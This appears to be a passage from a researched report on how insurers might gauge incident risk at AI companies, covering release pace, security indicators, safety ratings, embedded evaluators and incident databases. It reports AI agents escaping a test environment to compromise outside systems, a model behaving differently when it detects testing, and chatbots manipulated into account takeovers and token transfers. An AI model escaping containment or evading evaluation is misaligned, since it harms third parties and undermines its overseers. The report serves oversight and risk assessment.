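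AI coding tools may be changing the relationship between release pace and stability. DORA found that teams that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a later DORA report, says that incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half, which is hard to reconcile with the faster delivery the post also describes. The figures probably come from different samples. In October 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the software company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), used data on 22 million automated builds and tests to show that success rates for teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low. Release pace is a poor basis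 for a fixed rule if its meaning can shift this much within a year.

### Schedule pressure and the *Challenger* launch

Barkett and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to explain how a schedule can make people less cautious. Unlike a shuttle launch, a bad software release can usually be withdrawn. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, would fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

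Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but because those flights had come back safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. Under pressure to keep to it, the engineers had to show that night that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier somebody had to show that a launch was safe.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems to the people involved. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

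Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern at AI companies. Competition makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle, and each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next one. They admit they have no proof. Companies have revised their safety policies and lost safety researchers, but both could also happen at organizations that are learning from experience.

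One suggested way to distinguish a company that is learning from one that is drifting is to look at when it changes its safety policy. Learning should lead to changes after new safety findings, while drift should lead to looser rules after a competitor's move. An outsider could check this with little effort by putting the published revisions and competitors' releases on one timeline. However, each company would have few revisions, and in a busy year almost any revision will follow some competitor's release.

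If the *Challenger* account is right, the danger comes from immovable deadlines, and a high number of releases is a poor sign of those. Mozilla released new versions quickly, but a feature that wasn't ready waited for the next one. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI, in which a system is released to more users only after positive evidence that it is safe. Outsiders occasionally see a company delay a release, as in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying that it needed more time for safety tests. It released the model in August. Such delays would be a better sign of caution than a low release count if companies announced their dates in advance, but many don't.

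### Measuring pace at AI companies

Even the number of releases per year depends on what counts as a release. In 2025, Anthropic released new Claude models on six dates between February and November. An underwriter could record this as six releases, seven models (two came out on the same day in May) or four version numbers, from 3.7 to 4.5. The gaps between the dates ranged from 16 to 87 days and averaged 55. The shortest gap came before Haiku 4.5, a small model, so it may reflect the model's size more than haste.

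The time between finishing a model and releasing it is closer to what the underwriter wants to know, but companies seldom publish the date they finished training. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023, about seven months later. The date is also less meaningful for newer models, because companies often test early versions while still training the final one.

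The time outside testers get is the most direct measure. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, since Mozilla's testers also did far more work per day after the switch, but automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of.

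An underwriter who wants one figure for pace should probably ask each company how many days outside testers had with the released version or a close version. A company can answer in minutes, and a refusal would also be worth recording.

### Separating pace from exposure

Each release creates another chance for an incident, so companies with more releases will tend to have more incidents even if releasing faster doesn't make each release riskier. In the invented example below, a slow company makes 4 releases a year and a fast one makes 20. The fast company appears three times, each with a different assumption about how speed affects the risk per release.

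| | Releases per year | Chance of an incident per release | Expected incidents per year | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow company | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 19% |
| Fast company, if haste makes no difference | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 64% |
| Fast company, if haste does harm | 20 | 8% | 1.6 | 81% |
| Fast company, if small releases are safer | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 33% |

The expected number of incidents is the number of releases times the chance of an incident per release. The chance of at least one incident is 1 minus the chance that no release causes one. For the slow company, with four releases and a 5% chance of an incident at each, that is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%.

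The fast company has more incidents in all three rows, even where its releases are less than half as dangerous as the slow company's. A correlation between release counts and incidents would therefore not show whether haste is harmful. The fast company makes five times as many releases, so it would have five times as many incidents if its releases were equally risky. It has eight times as many if haste does harm and only twice as many if small releases are safer.

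The insurer needs only the raw count of incidents, but the engineer needs the chance of an incident per release. In the second row, a regulator who limited the fast company to 4 releases a year instead of 20 would cut its expected incidents from 1.0 to 0.2, but only if each release was no riskier than before. If the company packed the same changes into fewer, larger releases, the risk of each one might rise enough to cancel the benefit.

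Releases are only one measure of exposure, and data on the others, such as users and agent activity, are patchy. But dividing incident counts by the number of releases is easy, and an underwriter who doesn't do it will mostly be measuring how active a company is.

### Why a security budget is a poor measure

In the spring of 2014, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase told shareholders that by the end of the year the bank would be spending more than $250 million a year on cybersecurity, with about 1,000 people working on it. That summer, hackers stole contact details for nearly 76 million households from the bank. The chief executive then said the budget would probably double within five years.

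A large bank needs a large security budget because it has a great deal to protect, which also attracts many attackers. Across companies, more spending can therefore easily go with more breaches. Spending also rises after a breach, so a large budget may reflect the earlier failure as much as any improvement in protection. Measuring spending per employee adjusts for company size but not for the increase after a breach. It also doesn't show whether the money went on fixing known weaknesses or on software that nobody uses.

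The underwriter will rarely face these problems, because AI companies seldom disclose what they spend on security. Rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk, but not to publish a budget. Voluntary statements tend to list measures. When Anthropic tightened the protection of its models in May 2025, for example, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for some kinds of access. An outsider can't tell from the number how well the controls work, and another company might count the same measures as 30.

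### Predicting breaches from outside

For *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) collected 258 facts about organizations' networks instead of using budgets, and did so without the organizations' cooperation. One was the size of the network, and five were signs of poor management, such as websites with security certificates that browsers don't trust, or mail servers that strangers can use to send spam. The rest came from public blacklists and covered how many of an organization's internet addresses were sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks on each of 60 days, and how long and how often those numbers stayed unusually high.

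The researchers linked these facts to more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. For each source of incident reports, they trained the model on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half.

| Source of incident reports | Incidents in the study | Victims caught | Others wrongly flagged |
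|---|---|---|---|
| VERIS Community Database | About 700 | 88% | 10% |
| Hackmageddon | 300 | 96% | 10% |
| Web Hacking Incidents Database | About 150 | 80% | 5% |
| All three combined | More than 1,000 | 90% | 10% |

With a stricter threshold, the combined version caught 88% of victims and wrongly flagged only 4% of the others. It scored 0.84 on Peirce's measure, far better than the 0.52 for Finley's tornado forecasts. In the largest database, its forecasts were about as accurate for incidents up to a year ahead as for those in the following month, whereas bank examiners' ratings had fallen behind within three quarters.

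The precision was much lower, because reported victims made up far less than 1% of all organizations. If 5 in every 1,000 organizations have an incident, the combined version would flag 4 or 5 of them along with about 100 others, a precision of roughly 4%. The stricter threshold would raise this to 10%. The result could still be useful to an insurer, since a flagged organization would be nearly 80 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one, but a regulator who inspected every flagged organization would waste most of the visits.

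Exposure probably explains part of this success too. The researchers drew the organizations without incidents at random from about 2.9 million registered networks, many of which must be tiny, while an organization whose breach makes the news is likely to be large. Network size alone predicted incidents better than the five signs of poor management did. If the underwriter compared only large, well-known companies, the formula would lose this advantage and make more mistakes.

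The signs of poor management were weak predictors by themselves, but as a group they contributed more to the full formula than any other group. Untrusted website certificates were the most useful of the five signs, perhaps because most of the incidents were attacks on websites. Among the blacklist summaries, the duration and frequency of an organization's bad periods mattered about twice as much as their severity. Liu and colleagues interpret duration and frequency as a measure of how quickly an organization cleans up. This is close to what an underwriter hopes to learn from a security budget, but it is based on what the organization has done rather than what it has promised.

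The choice of formula made a big difference too. On the largest set of incidents, another common method, the support vector machine, caught only about 70% of victims and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. Dawes found that weights hardly matter when a formula uses a few well-chosen facts, each known to raise or lower the outcome. But with 258 facts, many of them daily counts that mean little individually, the method matters a lot, and finding a good one takes hundreds of past incidents.

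Unreported breaches are harder to deal with. The researchers randomly relabeled some victims as organizations without incidents, and the formula did just as well. But companies don't hide breaches at random. If those with poor security also fail to notice or report their breaches, some apparent false alarms were correct, and the formula partly predicts whether a breach will be discovered and reported, in addition to whether it will happen.

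Liu and colleagues also checked five of the biggest breaches of 2014. At a threshold of 0.85, their formula would have flagged four and missed the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. JPMorgan's $250 million security budget would have reassured an insurer, even though a hosting service that the bank used had a high risk score.

### Visible signs for AI companies

An underwriter can't fit a formula like this to nine AI companies, but could apply one already fitted to thousands of ordinary organizations. It would be most informative about ordinary breaches, such as stolen customer data or a hacked website. Companies that rent their computers are harder to score. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues could only assess the hosting company's whole network, which included all its other customers. An AI company that runs its products on a rented cloud would present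 the same problem. Google DeepMind presents a similar one, since much of what an outsider can see belongs to the rest of Google.

For these companies, the underwriter could record a few signs that don't depend on who owns the network. One is how long the company takes to fix a weakness reported by an outside researcher, which is the nearest equivalent of the clean-up times in the breach study. Another is whether the certificates on the company's own websites are in order. The share of job advertisements for security staff is also easy to collect, but it has some of the same faults as a budget, because a company may be hiring to replace people who left or to recover from a breach. None of these signs has a tested link with incidents at AI companies, but repair time seems the most promising because it measures something the company did.

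Even a perfect forecast of break-ins would leave out incidents that start inside an AI company. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating combined several security flaws to escape their test environment, then compromised another organization's live systems. Blacklists and certificates would have given little warning of the incident, because the weakness was in how OpenAI contained its own models. To learn of that weakness beforehand, an underwriter would have needed someone to examine the test environment.

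## How AI companies are assessed in detail

An underwriter who wants more than simple indicators can use two kinds of detailed assessment. Rating organizations grade many companies, mostly from published documents, and in the second half of 2026 a few outside assessors started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These assessors have seen evidence that can't be seen from outside the companies, although the companies can keep much of it out of the published reports. None of these assessments was designed to predict incidents, and none of the assessors has published a test of whether their assessments do.

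### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute sorts the 37 indicators of its *AI Safety Index* into six domains. The table gives an example from each, with the best grade any company received in July 2026.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before its release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- |
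| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company sets measurable danger thresholds | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Research on controlling very advanced AI | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions | B+ |

Staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026. Most of it was public, such as research papers, news reports, benchmark results and the documents companies publish with their models. In April, staff also emailed all nine companies 35 questions about matters that often stay private, including whistleblowing rules and the companies' ties to their outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

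Each reviewer then graded the companies only in the domains that reviewer knew about, so fewer than seven people graded some domains. They graded each company against a fixed standard rather than against its competitors. This avoids a weakness of Intelligent Monitoring, under which an English hospital could look good because the others were worse. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

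That last step gives every domain the same weight, however many indicators it has. If the reviewers had also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing only 1/60. But the institute doesn't publish the weights the reviewers chose, so readers couldn't tell if a reviewer had ignored half of the indicators in a domain.

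The index relies on people to weigh a lot of evidence, but most of that evidence is public, and the institute publishes the sheets its reviewers read. The missing comparison with a fixed rule would therefore be fairly easy to make.

Of the four simple indicators, only company structure is among the index's 37. The index doesn't measure release pace or staff turnover, and the institute leaves out security spending for lack of data. An underwriter might therefore learn different things from the grades and the simple indicators.

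### Scores, and what may have moved them

The Future of Life Institute published the previous edition in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
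| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | | Not in 2026 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The letter grades exaggerate some of the smaller changes. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score slipped by 0.03 and the boundary is 2.3. (The institute's own text still gives it a C+ in one place.)

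Some of the changes in the grades may reflect changes in the assessment rather than in the companies. Two of the eight reviewers left between the editions and a new one joined. The institute also added indicators for military use and for major safety incidents. Because the grades now count past incidents, it will be harder to test whether they predict later ones.

Whether a company returned the survey may also have affected its score. Only Meta and xAI changed whether they returned it, and Meta's score rose while xAI's fell. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Nearly half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators, and xAI's governance grade fell from D to F. There are other explanations for these changes. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, a reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment,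 and DeepSeek's score fell even further than xAI's although it ignored the survey both times. But an underwriter can't tell how much of a low score is due to a company's silence rather than poor practice, and the institute admits that it has the same difficulty.

### How far the reviewers agree

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A domain average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

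The choice of reviewers matters when companies' scores are close. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and each reviewer's grade typically differs by 0.7 (the distance from a B to a C+) from the grade a very large panel would give. The choice of reviewers would then typically shift a domain average by 0.35 (0.7 ÷ √4) and the overall score across six domains by about 0.14 (0.35 ÷ √6). If the errors are unrelated, the gap between two companies would be uncertain by about 0.2. On these invented numbers, the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless, the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is doubtful, and the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is almost certainly real.

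Averaging can't remove an error that all the reviewers share. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned about catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers have similar concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because it doesn't count the safety controls that customers can add. Mistral has an obvious interest in this argument, but if it is right, most of the reviewers probably made the same mistake, and a larger panel of similar people would make it too.

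A reviewer's general impression of a company may also affect all of its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places in all six domains. They may be better in every domain, but a reviewer who admires a company's research may be generous about its whistleblowing policy. The individual grades would help to distinguish these explanations, and the institute could release them without the reviewers' names.

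### Whether other ratings give the same order

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates how well AI companies manage risk. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The July 2026 index has the same order, except that Google DeepMind is above Meta. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match at least this closely about 4% of the time. SaferAI's order matches the December 2025 edition of the index less closely, even though that edition is nearer in time, because it also placed xAI above Meta.

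The agreement does little to show that either rating is right. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to rate safety frameworks, and it drew on AI Lab Watch, another project that tracks the companies, to rate safety research. All of these raters read much the same company documents, so they may all give a company credit for a test that its framework describes but that it never runs.

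A narrower rating can rank companies very differently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a research center at Stanford, measures how much developers disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. In its first edition, in October 2023, Meta scored 54 out of 100, OpenAI 48, Google 40 and Anthropic 36. The *AI Safety Index* puts Anthropic first among these four and Meta last. Timing explains part of the difference, since by the December 2025 edition of the Stanford index Meta had fallen to last among the six companies scored every time.

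### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors first got a partial view inside AI companies by checking what the companies had written about themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic then planned revisions, which METR covered in an updated review. This kind of assessment has changed what a company says about its risks, but it may not have changed the risks themselves.

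METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally might act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions.

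A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with two of these pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
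|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Subject | How much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of this is due to AI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models and selected documents | Within an agreed scope |
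| What the assessor may reveal about restrictions | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | The conditions and limits of its work |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessment's terms. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member, decides on their requests for further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. An insurer will therefore find no results about internal models in the public report, and would have to persuade OpenAI to share the full version as a condition of the policy.

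Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The first dispute came on December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they did.

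### What the insiders have found

METR has published the first findings, while the pilots at OpenAI have barely begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

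This took about 28 person-weeks for one subject at one company. Repeating it for all nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* would take about five person-years, and the result would still not be an estimate of any company's chance of an incident.

Readers also have to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than leaving the gaps unexplained, but outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

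The same work also shows what inside access can add. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company called a higher figure plausible. A reader of the public version would therefore have thought Anthropic more certain than it was. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

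Assessors can also see how a company treats its models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to what they find. None of the four simple indicators measures these procedures, and a company's published framework may describe only what the company intends to do.

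Even assessors with complete access to a model can miss important faults, as OpenAI did with one of its own. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model that it had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An outside assessor who had reviewed the old tests a month earlier might well have found nothing wrong with them.

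### Compulsory audits in Illinois

All of these assessors have access because a company invited them. An Illinois law of July 2026 will make some outside scrutiny compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and their internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must hand over all the material the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents they publish in redacted form.

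Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. An underwriter could check in minutes whether the summary mentions a failure to comply, and so use the result of a detailed assessment as a simple indicator.

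Whether a developer passes its audit may not predict much. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor's report must describe how far the developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises little might pass more easily than one that promises a lot. For instance, the *AI Safety Index* reviewers found that xAI has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releases, so an auditor can hardly fault the company for not following one. A failed audit would probably be more informative than a passed one, since it would show that the company didn't follow its own framework.

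### Documents, access and age

Raters who work from documents can miss gaps between a company's policy and its practice. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that it is true. Its reviewers had outside evidence about whistleblowing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, and judged that these companies' records were inconsistent with their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable written policy but had enforced an agreement not to criticize the company. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. Former employees and journalists may have looked less closely at those three companies.

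Assessors who test models directly have a different problem, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. English hospitals also gave inspectors special treatment, but inspectors could arrive unannounced. In October 2026, Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models. But its output also stated more often that it was being tested, and in one case its reasoning included a greeting to the evaluators. This made Apollo less confident in the good result. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

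Assessments of AI companies can also be out of date by the time they are published. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 edition on November 8. By the time the edition came out, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all released newer models. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. Bank examiners' ratings became less accurate than a formula after about nine months, and a bank's loans change more slowly than an AI company's models.

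Findings about a company's procedures may stay accurate longer than findings about a model, because a company can use the same monitoring system for successive models. METR's assessment of February and March 2026 covered companies rather than individual models, and METR intended it to be repeatable. If it is repeated regularly, readers could at least see how quickly its findings change.

### From assessment to forecast

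The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' practices visible and comparable in order to put pressure on their reputations. An index can do this well without predicting incidents. SaferAI rates the quality of risk management, Transluce will judge OpenAI's tests, and the Illinois auditors will check compliance. METR has investigated how the AI agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, which may help explain that incident but does not forecast future ones.

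METR's agreement that catastrophic risk from certain models was low comes closest to a forecast, but it is nearly impossible to score. Suppose assessors judge the risk to be low at all nine companies every year for ten years. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% per company per year, there would be a 91% chance that none happened in those 90 company-years. If it were 1%, there would still be a 40% chance that none happened. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the assessors had been right.

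Less serious incidents happen often enough to learn from. At the end of an assessment, METR or a panel of reviewers could record the probability that each company will have a certain kind of incident in the next 12 months, defined clearly enough that nobody could later dispute whether one had occurred. This might add a day to an 11-week assessment, and an insurer could start scoring the forecasts a year later.

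## What the AI incident record measures

Anyone who forecasts incidents at AI companies needs a list of incidents to score the forecasts against. Several public lists exist, but they contain only events that somebody noticed, made public and recorded. A company can appear often because it is careless, but also because it has a billion users, journalists follow it closely, or it looks hard for its own faults and publishes what it finds.

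### From an event to an entry

In April 2026, hackers found they could get Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. They took over many accounts, including an old Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora's. They defaced some and put others up for sale.

These takeovers became Incident 1510 in the AI Incident Database only after somebody noticed them, a journalist or Meta published something, an editor wrote an entry, and a coder named Meta. Other events drop out at each of these steps.

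People who lose an account notice quickly, but a job applicant ranked last by a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved. Companies also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The incident databases depend mostly on the press. Of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to companies with US securities filings, the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) in those filings. They may have disclosed others elsewhere, such as in blog posts. The figure also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

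An editor then decides whether the event qualifies. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An allegation of harm is enough. Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Working safeguards can therefore keep some events out of a company's record.

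The last step is to name the company responsible, and several may qualify. In May 2026, an X user tricked a trading bot into sending $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. For this incident, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists both xAI, whose Grok model was linked to the bot, and Bankr, which made the bot. *Whose Risks Count?* uses a narrower rule and doesn't count an incident against a company that supplied only a component, such as the model inside another firm's product. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts per organization depend on how editors currently tag entries, and can change when editors clean up old entries.

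The number of entries for a company is therefore a product:

recorded incidents = incidents that happen × share noticed × share of those published and recorded × share of those that a coder links to the company

In the invented example below, the careless company has three times as many incidents as the careful one and half as many entries.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 60 |
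| Somebody notices | 16 (80%) | 18 (30%) |
| Somebody publishes and a database records | 12 (75%) | 9 (50%) |
| A coder names the company | 12 (100%) | 6 (67%) |

An underwriter who set prices by the number of recorded incidents would charge the careful company more. The same error would distort a test of the simple indicators, because if the careful company notices more incidents by employing more security staff, security staff will look like a cause of incidents.

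### The databases

Three public databases cover AI incidents in general.

| Database | How entries arise | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and editors submit reports, and editors write the entries | Entry numbers had reached at least 1846 by late 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | An independent project collects incidents and controversies, partly from public submissions | With the AI Incident Database, 2,872 separate incidents by September 2026 |
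| OECD monitor | Programs sort news stories | About 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |

AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") covers controversies involving algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for those months. It added 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. Some of this growth comes from older incidents. The entries added from May to July include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, so a forecast of the yearly number of new entries is partly a forecast of how many older incidents the editors will add.

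The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses automation to find and classify AI incidents in the news, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The larger model also classifies the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label.

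Hazards can be very remote. On OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the hazards for December 1, 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning about falling asset prices and a plan to put a data center in orbit. The programs also misjudge harm. One entry from that day, classed as an incident, combines real attacks on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a fictional company's simulated network. A second entry appears to cover the same Canadian attacks. An underwriter who simply counted entries would wrongly attribute a real break-in to OpenAI.

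### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The table, based on the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, shows the databases' definitions alongside two legal ones.

| Term | What must have happened | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident (AI Incident Database) | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Included |
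| AI incident (AIAAIC) | A sudden event that becomes public and causes harm or could cause it | Included |
| AI incident (OECD) | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Separate, as hazards |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Excluded |
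| Critical safety incident (California's SB 53) | Death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or after the developer loses control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Only some cases of deception |

California's clause on deception covers only deception that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

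The Instagram takeovers clearly meet the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. Under the EU's definition, it is debatable whether they seriously harmed property or breached privacy law. They are not a critical safety incident under California's definition, because nobody died or was injured and the chatbot didn't deceive Meta. A model that deceived its developer without harming anyone could qualify in California, but the incident would not appear in a public database unless somebody published it.

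People disagree about which AI incidents are serious. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of entries in the public AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a check of this method in which two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the experts had the same reports and instructions. An underwriter who wants to use only the serious entries would therefore need to check labels such as "severe" before basing financial decisions on them.

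### Merging 9,001 incidents

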